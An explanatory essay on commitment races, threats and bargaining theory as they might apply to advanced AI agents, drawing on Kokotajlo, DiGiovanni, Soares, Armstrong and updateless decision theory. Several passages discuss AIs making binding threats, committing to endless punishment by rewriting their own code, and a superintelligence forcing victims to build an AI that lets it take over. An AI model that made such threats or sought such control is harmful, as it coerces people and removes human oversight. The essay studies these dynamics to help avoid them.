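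Fearon also considered whether wars happen because the parties can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. He found this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually make side payments or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that such disputes are really commitment problems, because a lottery can replace a war only if the loser will honour the result.

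Fearon's states fight because they can't bind themselves. In Kokotajlo's commitment races the cause is almost the opposite, since agents fight after binding themselves to incompatible demands. AIs that could prove how they would behave in future might avoid the preventive war in the example above. They could also make what DiGiovanni calls a mock fight deal, in which the parties divide the pie according to their chances of winning and avoid the losses of fighting. But many other divisions are also better for both sides than war. If the pie is worth 10 and war is worth 3 to each side, an agent could commit to taking 6.9 and leave the other 3.1. If both agents do this, their demands add up to more than the pie and they fight.

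### Would capable agents see the trap?

One objection is that no capable agent would be stupid enough to make such a commitment when even a human can see the danger. Kokotajlo replies that each agent weighs the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of influencing others who may be learning about it. The second benefit makes agents commit sooner, and with less knowledge, than would be best for them as a group.

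He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. A player who ends it takes the larger share of a pot, and a player who passes lets the pot grow. Both gain if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to end the game just before the other does.

A commenter objected that commitments limit what an agent can do later, so an agent able to bind itself would be very reluctant to do so. Kokotajlo answered that he had allowed for this drawback. An agent can be reluctant to commit early and still do so earlier than would be best for everyone.

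DiGiovanni adds that AIs might face high-stakes bargaining well before they become extremely capable. Skill at solving collective action problems may not carry over to bargaining, because in bargaining each agent also has to deal with other capable agents' goals. Human developers might also build their own bad decisions about commitments into early AIs.

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who appears to be committed. The responder he proposes for the Ultimatum Game accepts unfair offers just rarely enough that nobody gains by committing to one. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these cases well, and pointed out that such a responder is not a consequentialist in the narrow sense he uses. He is less confident that the AIs people build will be this rational. Developers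 might use a standard decision theory, or an AI might pick one up early on because consequentialist reasoning works well in most situations. The AI could then get caught in a commitment race before it had learned to reason better.

Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, so they might be rare among AIs too. Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt the comparison:

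- An AI could commit itself to endless punishment by altering its own code, which humans can't do.
- Others would find its commitments easier to believe, especially if they could predict its reasoning.
- Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human.
- Reputation may restrain AIs less, partly because their threats could be more devastating and partly because they may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.

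Humans also make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no government can stop them, and Kokotajlo wants AIs to do better. He illustrates the danger of easy commitment with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents were lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he had no way to make that resolution binding.

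A third group of critics expects that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes they are right but wouldn't rely on it. The hope seems weak, because the argument for committing early is correct when the opponent will learn of the commitment and give in.

A commenter also pointed out that a commitment is useless if the other party never learns of it. If a driver in Chicken puts on a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to do so. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is a kind of commitment, since the blindfolded driver will act on her existing beliefs whatever the other does. She may hope that he sees the blindfold and swerves. If both are blindfolded and each expects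 the other to swerve, they will still crash.

### Learned defences against exploitation

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful, although commitment races remain one of his main priorities. He suspects that no simple decision theory, such as CDT, EDT or an updateless theory, would do well among many different agents who learn about each other and can modify themselves. Many humans might do better, because evolution and culture have given people defences against exploitation, such as the desire for revenge and shared ideas of fairness. He thinks realistic AIs will also have learned such defences, unless someone deliberately builds them as pure consequentialists. An AI could, for instance, reject any option that amounts to letting someone exploit it, even if doing so leaves it much worse off.

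Agents gain less from bullying if many others have such defences. Kokotajlo concludes that agents who understand commitment races have a reason to stop being consequentialists. He also suggests that an AI could avoid thinking in detail about hostile agents until it has found good principles for bargaining.

DiGiovanni replied that refusing to give in protects an agent only from those who adjust their behaviour to that refusal. An aggressive agent may avoid adjusting because, like the defender, it fears losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo granted that others may still attack an agent that never gives in, even though they gain nothing by it. Both expect such attackers to be uncommon. DiGiovanni thinks they would probably need to have very unusual values and little to lose, but he is unsure how common such values would be among misaligned AIs.

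Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He thinks the solution may be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trade and cooperation. He also doubts that humans are well defended against threats. Many people obey empty threats of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from humans or defer to them might inherit these weaknesses, and future threats may be unlike anything evolution or history has prepared humans for. He can imagine a top tier of superintelligences that cooperate with one another and exploit everyone else.

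Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Governments also make demands, such as taxes, but these are much milder. Dai replied that today's rulers can't take everything, because they need people's labour and have to worry about rebellion. But a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over.

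Dai seems to have the stronger argument about acausal threats. The kidnapping example depends on a government strong enough to punish kidnappers, and there may be no such authority over civilisations that know each other only through simulations. Kokotajlo accepts that AIs that defer to humans would handle the problem only about as well as the humans do. He thinks this accounts for a large part of the risk of severe conflict.

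### Committing before looking

In April 2025, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that artificial superintelligences (ASI) can avoid commitment races simply by choosing their commitments carefully before simulating anyone else. It argued that an agent can take its time as long as it hasn't yet read the others' commitments and doesn't use so much computing power that nobody else could simulate its reasoning.

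Two agents who do this may still make incompatible demands. According to the essay, sharing a pie allows many intermediate demands, unlike Chicken, and agents can limit the damage when their demands overlap slightly. For example, each might commit to taking 51% of the pie, to destroying anything the other takes above 49%, and to destroying another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%.

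If both end up with a share of x, then x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), which gives x = 47, 3 points less than an even split. If both demand D and follow the same rule, each gets 200 − 3D, which falls to zero when D reaches 66⅔.

| Each demands | Each receives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 66⅔% or more | 0% |

The extra punishment is meant to deter greedy demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%. If the other agent turned out to want 51%, the greedy agent would still keep 49%, as much as it could have got with a modest demand. But the extra punishment makes large disagreements very damaging, so the proposal depends on superintelligences guessing each other's demands well, which the essay assumes they will do.

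The essay's solution requires both agents to settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough for the other's threats to influence them. The day after posting the essay, its writer gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns agents that have turned themselves into what the writer calls "rocks with an ultimatum", which make one demand and can't change it. An agent that otherwise refuses to yield might make an exception for rocks that committed themselves before they could know about the exception. This helps the agent whenever it meets such a rock, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become one, because the exception excludes those who did so in response to it. But if agents generally make this exception, an agent that commits itself early, without knowing about the exception, wins again,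 and the race to commit first may return. The writer now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

A commenter defended refusing for a different reason, arguing that a refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock can no longer respond. If people often turned themselves into rocks to hide unfair decisions, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse it. The writer conceded that this might be the better argument, but noted that it works only if the later refusal somehow influenced the agent that became a rock. That agent may have had too simple a mind to simulate the one refusing it. The writer thought this influence might still be possible if the more complex agent's reasoning was made up of simpler parts that the simpler agent could imagine.

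## Does refusing threats stop them from being made?

A refusal deters only threateners who take it into account. Some threateners are responsive and threaten only people they expect to give in. Others are committed and make their threat whatever the victim is going to do, then punish her if she refuses. The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example is responsive, because she sends no letter when she predicts a refusal. The "rocks with an ultimatum" in the April 2025 essay are committed. Responsive threateners will leave an agent alone if they can predict that she will refuse, but committed ones will punish her.

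### When refusing is worth it

Suppose that a victim loses d if she gives in to a threat and H if she is punished for refusing, and that a share c of potential threateners are committed. If she always gives in, every potential threatener threatens her, and she loses d to each. If she always refuses, only the committed ones threaten her, and she loses an average of cH per potential threatener. Refusing is therefore better when c is less than d/H. If d is 1 and H is 100, refusing is better only when less than 1% of potential threateners are committed.

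| Committed share | Average loss from always paying | Average loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 |

The calculation is the same as for the blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, and the two risks add up. If 0.4% of threateners are committed, and 0.7% of the rest mistake a refuser for a payer and then carry out their threat, the average loss from refusing is about 1.1, and paying becomes the better policy.

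The 1% figure assumes that the victim's policy doesn't affect how many people threaten her or how much they demand. If a reputation for paying attracted ten times as many threateners, always paying would cost 10 instead of 1, and refusing would be better whenever the committed share was below 10%. Demands may also rise, since someone who pays 1 to avoid losing 100 would probably also pay 50. Against demands of 50, refusing is better whenever the committed share is below 50%.

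If responsive threateners accurately predict that an agent will refuse, any threat she receives must come from a committed threatener. As in the blackmail case, an FDT agent with a good policy of refusing would still refuse, and lose 100 instead of 1.

### Why the committed share is not fixed

Refusing responsive threateners and paying only committed ones gives the responsive ones a reason to become committed, since they would then be paid. If 0.5% of threateners are committed at first and the victim can tell which they are, she loses 0.005 on average under this policy, compared with 0.5 if she refuses everyone. But if all the responsive threateners become committed, she loses 1 to each of them. The policy becomes worse than refusing everyone once about half of the responsive threateners have converted.

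Soares uses this argument against the plan to threaten a misaligned AI by making later copies of it suffer. He concedes that an LDT agent could give in to people foolish enough to carry out such a threat even though it wouldn't work. It would do so if nobody else it might meet would exploit its willingness to give in by making themselves disregard refusals and hiding the evidence. But he expects that others would do this if it let them take some of the AI's resources, so he concludes that the AI should refuse. He calls this expectation a fairly strong guess about which agents exist.

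He also doubts that the humans in this plan are committed. They would have to spend their resources on punishing the AI's copies even after seeing that it never gives in to threats. If they make the threat because it might work, their choice depends on how they expect the AI to respond, and the AI can ignore them. If they would punish the copies for no reason, the punishment doesn't depend on what the AI does, so giving in wouldn't help it.

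However, someone may punish refusers and spare payers whether or not she expects the threat to work, and this gives her victims a reason to pay. Soares considers creatures that evolved to behave this way, and he is less sure how the AI should respond to them. He still leans towards refusal, partly because if such creatures were common, an AI that gave in to all of them could lose most of what it had.

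Suppose 5% of threateners committed themselves for reasons unrelated to the victim's policy. She then loses 5 on average by refusing everyone, but at most 1 by paying the committed ones, even if every responsive threatener commits too. The incentive argument can then justify refusal only if paying would also attract many more threateners or lead to much larger demands. Soares may be right that it would, since a great many agents could be willing to alter themselves for a share of a superintelligence's resources, but that depends on which agents exist and doesn't follow from LDT.

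### The same argument on the threatener's side

DiGiovanni objects that a threatener can reason in the same way as the victim. The victim ignores threats because giving in would encourage people to make them, and the threatener can likewise ignore refusals because backing down would encourage people to refuse. Each regards the other's commitment as an attempt to influence its own behaviour.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Suppose each chooses between two policies. The table lists Bob's gain or loss first.

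| | Alice threatens only if she expects payment | Alice threatens and punishes regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays only if she is committed | 0, 0 | −1,000, 1,000 |
| Bob always refuses | 0, 0 | −10,000, −500 |

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, Bob always refuses and Alice leaves him alone. In the other, Alice commits and Bob pays. Bob should refuse if Alice learns his policy before choosing hers, and Alice should commit if Bob learns her policy before choosing his.

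When neither Alice nor Bob knows the other's policy, each has to guess. Alice gains $1,000 by committing if Bob gives way and loses $500 if he doesn't, so committing is worthwhile if he has more than a one in three chance of giving way. Bob saves $1,000 by refusing if Alice would adapt to his policy, but loses an extra $9,000 if she has already committed, so he should refuse if the chance that she has already committed is below 10%.

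Suppose Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob will give way, while Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she has already committed. Committing is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = $100 to Alice. Refusing costs Bob 0.05 × 10,000 = $500 on average, compared with $1,000 if he is willing to pay. So she commits, he refuses, and he loses everything he owns.

In this example, Bob needs to be much more confident than Alice, because harming him would cost her little. If pressing the button cost her $9,000, she would commit only if she were more than 90% sure he would give way. Refusal therefore works best against people who would lose a lot by carrying out their threats.

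A commenter made a similar objection to Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that it makes sense to try to shape the incentives of an opponent who is likely to adapt, and to adapt to one who is likely to be stubborn. Which of these an AI does may depend on the beliefs it starts with. For instance, an AI that believes most others are simulating it and adapting to it has a reason to be stubborn. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would act so that nobody gains by trying to outmanoeuvre them, rather than compete to be the more sophisticated player. They would refuse anyone who still tried to outmanoeuvre them. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why we should expect most of them to.

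In answer to DiGiovanni, Kokotajlo distinguishes being exploited from being harmed. Exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so an agent who never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them. When Alice presses the button, Bob is harmed but not exploited, because she ends up $500 poorer. DiGiovanni replied that it is almost trivially true that people who never concede to bullies can't be exploited by them, but the hard part is avoiding the harm.

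The distinction still matters for choosing a policy. Some agents may care about denying a bully any gain, separately from their own losses, and would accept more risk than the d/H condition allows. Kokotajlo notes that even consequentialists may value justice for its own sake. An agent that cares only about its own losses has to estimate how many threateners are already committed. Refusing may be a mistake even if they are as uncommon as DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo expect. If the punishment is 100 times as bad as meeting the demand, and one threatener in 50 is committed, the expected loss from refusing is twice the loss from giving in.

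### What counts as a threat?

An agent who refuses threats but wants to trade has to be able to tell a threat from an offer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, tried to define the difference in *extortion and trade negotiations*. He starts from a default, which is what happens if the extorter leaves the victim alone. A threat then counts as extortion when four conditions hold:

- The best outcome for the extorter is that the victim surrenders.
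- Surrendering leaves the victim worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than either backing down or the default.
- Carrying out the threat also leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining. Armstrong points out that trade negotiations are full of implicit threats to walk away, but a buyer whose seller walks away is usually no worse off than if they had never met. Fairness is not part of the definition. He says many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default, although they aimed at fair treatment.

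But people often disagree about the default. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do. Nozick suggested that when what usually happens differs from what morally ought to happen, the default should be whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

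Nozick asked when one person coerces another. An agent deciding whether to refuse a demand needs to know how refusing would affect the other side's behaviour. The questions may have different answers, as two cases illustrate.

In the first case, workers earn 100 a day and their firm makes a profit of 50. Their contract has expired, and they say they will strike unless they get 110. During a strike they would earn nothing and the firm would lose 30 a day on rent and other fixed costs.

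In the other case, a company alone supplies a part that costs 20 to make and is worth 100 to a manufacturer. The supplier has always charged 50. Its costs haven't changed, but it now asks for 80 and will not sell for less.

| Baseline | The strike | The price rise |
|---|---|---|
| What was happening before | A threat, because the firm would have kept its profit of 50 | A threat to an old customer, but an offer to a new one |
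| What the other side would do if it could not influence you | A threat, if the workers would have stayed for 100 | A threat, because selling at 50 is still profitable |
| What the other side owes you | No threat, if the workers are free to leave | No threat, unless the buyer has a right to the old price |

The first baseline favors whoever had the better deal before. Oddly, it also makes the supplier's price a threat to one customer and an offer to another, even when the part and the price are the same.

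A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed the second baseline, which is what would happen if the other party thought that neither trade nor extortion was possible. In the table, this is what the other party would do if the recipient's response were fixed. This baseline separates threats from what Parfit (1984) called warnings, where carrying out the announced act would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker. He used "threat" for cases where it would be worse for both. If the workers had another job waiting at 105, they would leave whether or not the firm could be persuaded, so telling the firm this would be a warning. A supplier whose costs had risen to 60 would also be giving a warning, because it would stop selling at 50 anyway.

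This baseline also makes the other side's position a threat. If the firm could not move the workers from 110, it would pay that and still keep 40, so its insistence on paying only 100 is an attempt to influence them. A manufacturer that refuses to pay more than 50 is also making a threat, because it would pay 80 if it had no hope of changing the supplier's mind. If both sides in the wage dispute use this baseline and never give in to threats, the result is a strike. The workers then lose 100 a day, and the firm loses 80 compared with its old profit.

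The third baseline avoids this if the parties agree on their rights. If they disagree about whether the buyer is entitled to the old price, they end up arguing about the contract, the law or morality. Agents with different values, or civilisations that have never met, may have no shared rules to appeal to.

The same commenter suggested a more strategic test. A proposal is extortion if its target is better off being known to refuse such proposals, and trade if she is better off being known to accept them. This works well for a protection racket, because nobody benefits from being known to pay protection money, but less well for dividing the gains from trade. The manufacturer would benefit from being known never to pay more than 21 for the part, since the supplier would still make a profit of 1 at that price, so any higher price looks like extortion by this test. The commenter acknowledged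 the difficulty, saying that he would like people to trade with him without committing to take either 90% of the gains or only 10%.

Another commenter asked whether the target would regret that the other party had ever existed. Even at a price of 80, the manufacturer would be glad the supplier existed, but the shopkeeper would be better off without the racketeer. This test picks out people who go out of their way to create problems and then charge to remove them. Intentions can be hard to establish, though. One commenter imagined a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. That looks like blackmail, but perhaps they just happened to be in his shot. Or perhaps photographers who work near places where couples meet in secret earn more and the others have gone out of business, even if none of those who remain planned to blackmail anyone.

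In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship. An extorter says he will hurt the victim unless his demand is met. Someone engaged in brinkmanship says he will call off the deal, which also hurts the other party, unless he gets a better offer. Armstrong argues that extortion is much more powerful because its default point is different. One reason is that a victim of brinkmanship may be able to find another partner, whereas an extorter can harm his victim no matter who she deals with. The strike and the price rise are closer to brinkmanship, although a firm that has already signed leases may lose more from a strike than it would have lost by never hiring anyone.

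A policy of refusing all threats therefore leaves much undecided. In a pure case such as Alice's button, she is making a threat by most baselines, and the agent only has to judge how likely she is to be committed. In a dispute over wages or prices, the agent first needs a view about what each side is entitled to. Two agents can both follow the rule sincerely and still fight because they start from different baselines.

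### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

Another approach is to divide the gains in a way that rewards threats as little as possible. In Nash's threat model, described earlier, players can get a larger share by finding ways to hurt the other player more, or to do so with less harm to themselves. The ROSE value, which a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed, is meant to remove much of this incentive. It applies most simply to games in which the players can pay each other.

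Suppose that Dan can do one of three things, while all Carol can do is pay him.

| Dan's act | Carol's payoff | Dan's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please himself | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Help Carol | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harm Carol | −20 | 3 | −17 |

Helping gives the highest total, so in each solution Dan helps and Carol pays him something. If he can threaten her as in Nash's model, harming her is the disagreement point. Helping raises the total from −17 to 10, and the players split the gain of 27 equally. Carol ends up with −6.5 and Dan with 16.5. She is worse off than if he had pleased himself. If Dan could make her lose 2,000 instead of 20, his payoff would rise to 1,006.5.

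Under the ROSE value, Carol pays Dan just enough to make helping as good for him as the act he likes best. That act gives him 4 and helping gives him 2, so she pays him 2. Carol ends up with 6 and Dan with 4. How much he could hurt her doesn't affect the result, because he would never choose to harm her for its own sake.

ROSE stands for random-order surplus extraction. When both players have several acts available, the ROSE value is the average of two hypothetical results, one with each player moving first. The first mover chooses the act from which it can gain most after giving the other just enough to cooperate, and the other gets the rest of the highest possible total. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value never changes when players are given a button that destroys some of another player's payoff, whatever that other player does, without reducing their own.

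Conditional threats are harder to neutralise. Suppose Dan has 10 dollars, which he can keep or hand to Carol. He keeps it whether he moves first or second, so the ROSE value gives him all 10. Now suppose Carol gets a device that she can arm at no cost. Once armed, it will make Dan lose 100 if he keeps the money. If Carol moves first, she arms it and Dan hands over the 10 dollars. If Dan moves first, he has already decided to keep the money, so she gains nothing by arming it. The average of the two cases is 5 each, so Carol gains half of Dan's money by having the device.

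This is still less than the full 10 dollars she would get under the CoCo value, an older solution for games with payments that works much like Nash's threat model. Making the device more destructive doesn't increase her share under the ROSE value. Diffractor says that, in general, such threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, not how badly they hurt the victim. Diffractor later reported a different solution that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said that it still needed much work.

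The ROSE value describes a division that two bargainers could agree to use, but it can't stop a committed threatener who rejects it. One commenter questioned whether a good solution should ignore conditional threats. Someone who defends his gold makes stealing it worse for the thief, and the thief shouldn't be able to dismiss this as a threat. If Dan had stolen the 10 dollars from Carol, her device would be a way of getting her own money back. The payoffs would be unchanged, so a rule based only on payoffs would still award them 5 dollars each.

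## Does deciding by policy prevent commitment races?

An updateless driver in Chicken can dare without throwing out her steering wheel, because a policy of daring looked best beforehand, even if she never committed to it. Some people conclude that updateless agents have no reason to race to commit. On their view, such agents could think for as long as they liked, then do what a wiser version of their past selves would have committed to, and disregard anything that would weaken their bargaining position. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, disagreed in 2024. He argued that every agent has to decide which of its acts may depend on what it learns about others, and that no rule for deciding this works for all starting beliefs.

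### The cost of responding to others

A driver who waits to see what the other driver does, and gives way if he dares, never crashes. But if he knows she will give way, he can dare, as in the races described earlier. If she dares whatever he does, he can't exploit her this way, but she will crash into anyone else who dares no matter what.

Thinking about the other driver has the same advantage and drawback as watching him. Suppose a driver initially believes that others swerve with probability 0.9. Daring is then worth 3.1 and swerving 2.8, as calculated earlier, so she would dare. Further thought would lower her estimate to 0.5, making daring worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 and swerving worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so she would swerve.

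She has to choose her policy before she knows where her thinking will lead, even though thinking first and then swerving seems obviously right. Say she gives an 80% chance to concluding that the other driver will certainly swerve, and a 20% chance to concluding that the probability is only 0.5. These average out to 0.9, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. If nobody reacts to her policy, thinking first is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, which is better than the 3.1 she expects from daring straight away.

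But a man who would swerve against someone determined to dare might commit to daring against a woman who thinks first, because he expects her to work out what he has done and swerve. She then gets 1 from him instead of 4. If such men make up a share e of the drivers she might meet, thinking first is worth 3.6 − 3e.

| Share who would exploit a driver who thinks first | Think first | Dare regardless |
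|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.1 |

If she expects more than one driver in six to exploit her, her best policy is to dare no matter what she later concludes. If she then arrives at 0.5, she dares anyway, even though she now expects −0.5 from daring and 2 from swerving. If two drivers start from these beliefs and their choices aren't logically dependent, they will crash.

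Both the 0.9 and the estimate of e come from her starting beliefs. She can't safely improve them by studying other drivers, because she is trying to limit the influence of that kind of thinking. This is why Soto doubts there is a general rule. An agent with different starting beliefs would draw the line elsewhere, and neither agent would be making a mistake by its own standards.

Soto argues that she can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. That decision would depend on what she had learned, so others could exploit it in the same way. If it didn't depend on what she had learned, she would be following her starting beliefs again. She could avoid the problem if she knew in advance exactly when a piece of information would help her and when it would hurt, because she could then plan to use it only where it helped. But real agents seldom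 know this.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid or fear information. When she learns something, he wrote, she reacts as her past self would have wanted. Knowing something should hurt her only if another agent punishes her for having learned it, and he thinks the punisher should lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and admitted that he had caricatured them as scared of information. They decide in advance whether a given act may depend on what they learn. The driver in the example can think as much as she likes and know that the figure is 0.5. She still dares, because her starting beliefs favoured a policy under which that knowledge doesn't change what she does.

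Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the charge that updateless agents must stay ignorant, but it doesn't prevent the crash. His claim that the other side must lose also seems doubtful in Chicken. If a man dares against a driver who will swerve, he gets 4 instead of the 3 he would get if both swerved. She can remove this advantage by refusing to swerve, but then she may crash into someone who had already committed to daring.

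A commenter doubted that updateless agents could race. The commenter argued that such an agent, in working out its decision, only discovers what it was always going to do, so neither agent decides first. Soto accepted that each agent's algorithm fixes its decision, but pointed out that neither agent knows the result beforehand. If each believes that its own daring makes the other more likely to swerve, each may still have reason to settle on daring before thinking further.

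### When both agents are updateless

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments. An agent might have made a demand only because it hadn't thought of some impartial way to divide the gains. If knowing about it wouldn't have weakened the agent's position, its past self would have wanted it to use that knowledge, so it can now.

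Knowledge of the other side's demand is different, because it can weaken an agent's position. If two updateless agents keep their choices independent of each other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has reason to dare if its starting beliefs make it confident enough that the other will swerve. Two drivers who knew that their choices were logically dependent would compare 3 with −5 and both swerve. But agents with different starting beliefs and ways of reasoning can't assume that their choices are dependent.

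DiGiovanni also questions whether an agent could be updateless only when it mattered. Ordinary updating works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent may find it hard to stop when a critical one comes. It would also have to work out which policy would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. Others may not believe that it will behave so unusually, in which case its policy won't deter them. For example, if a man wrongly expects an updateless driver to swerve once she sees him dare, he will dare and they will crash.

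### Revising the starting beliefs

An agent's starting beliefs may be bad because she never thought of some important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed a remedy in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best given those corrected beliefs. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to her old policy.

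They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first and perfectly foresees how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she would dare no matter what it did, so she adopts a policy of always daring. She is then surprised to see the predictor dare, and considers for the first time that there might be "crazy" predictors, who dare no matter what she is going to do.

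Let p be the probability she now thinks she should have given to the predictor being crazy. Always daring is worth −10p, and a policy of swerving if the predictor dares is worth −1.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if p = 1/2 | Average if p = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10, while closed-minded Alice dares and crashes. But an open-minded agent is still updateless, so if Alice settles on p = 1/20, she keeps to her policy of always daring and crashes. She does so even though the predictor in front of her must be crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved.

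Open-mindedness also makes Alice easier to exploit. If p is 1/2, a normal predictor can foresee that if she sees it dare, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version of the agent that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would let it be exploited in this way. That version always dares, and loses 5 on average when p is 1/2. They show that no agent can always avoid such exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best given its corrected beliefs, and they prefer the exploitable version.

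A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke its commitments. The paper's defenders replied that the agent gives up no expected value when judged by its corrected beliefs. This is right if the corrected beliefs are better than the old ones, but Macé and colleagues don't say how to set the new probabilities. They discuss a popular rule that keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. That rule doesn't determine how probable a newly considered possibility should be, and philosophers have found cases where the ratios ought to change.

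They also ask when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. One possible reason is that others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent that expected this would have reason to fix its policy before it thought of anything that might change its mind, which would restart the commitment race.

### Learning from evidence as well as new ideas

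Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues for letting the starting beliefs of updateless decision theory (UDT) change more freely. In its example, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always citing the same coin toss, which landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. A fully updateless agent who can afford it pays forever for the sake of the case where the coin landed heads, even though she has known for years that it didn't.

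The problem is more general, because an agent that has to learn which world it lives in must start with a very wide range of hypotheses, including some strange ones. Demski describes a Lizard World whose inhabitants richly reward anyone who would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. An updateless agent that gave this world enough initial probability would refuse, however clear it became that there were no lizards. Similarly, a driver might keep daring after many crashes because her policy would have done well in a world of timid drivers.

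Demski suggests that an agent might update on each fact after a delay, so that it pays Omega in the early weeks and stops later. An imaginary critic in his essay objects that such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave their own decision procedure unchanged. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, so updateless agents may well be stable under some conditions. Demski's other reply, which doesn't depend on their stability, is that a policy that looks best by an agent's starting beliefs is worth keeping only if those beliefs deserve to be trusted.

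This goes further than the original proposal. One of its originators pointed out, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that they had meant the agent to revise its starting beliefs only when it thought of new possibilities or reflected on how to set them. Eventual updating should help most when agents meet repeatedly. In a single encounter with very high stakes, conflict may break out before the agent updates.

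Adding hypotheses along the way can also interfere with ordinary learning. The name "open-minded" comes from a method in the philosophy of science that lets an agent add hypotheses as they occur to her. Sterkenburg and de Heide, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, showed that this method loses the standard guarantee that her predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. They offer an amended method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

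### Bargaining between an agent's own hypotheses

Demski made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). In its example, an AI's designers want it to fill the universe with whatever humans value, which is equally likely to be puppies or rainbows. The AI will soon be able to tell which. Puppies are harder to make, so a universe of puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, while a universe of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. In either case, humans care as much about what the AI would have made in the other case as about what it actually makes.

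| AI's policy | Value if humans want puppies | Value if humans want rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to want | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI therefore always makes rainbows, even after it learns that humans want puppies. Demski proposes choosing the policy by Nash bargaining between the two hypotheses. If bargaining fails, the AI falls back on the policy of an agent that updates, so the bargain must do at least as well as that policy under each hypothesis. Here, no policy can improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the AI makes whatever humans turn out to want.

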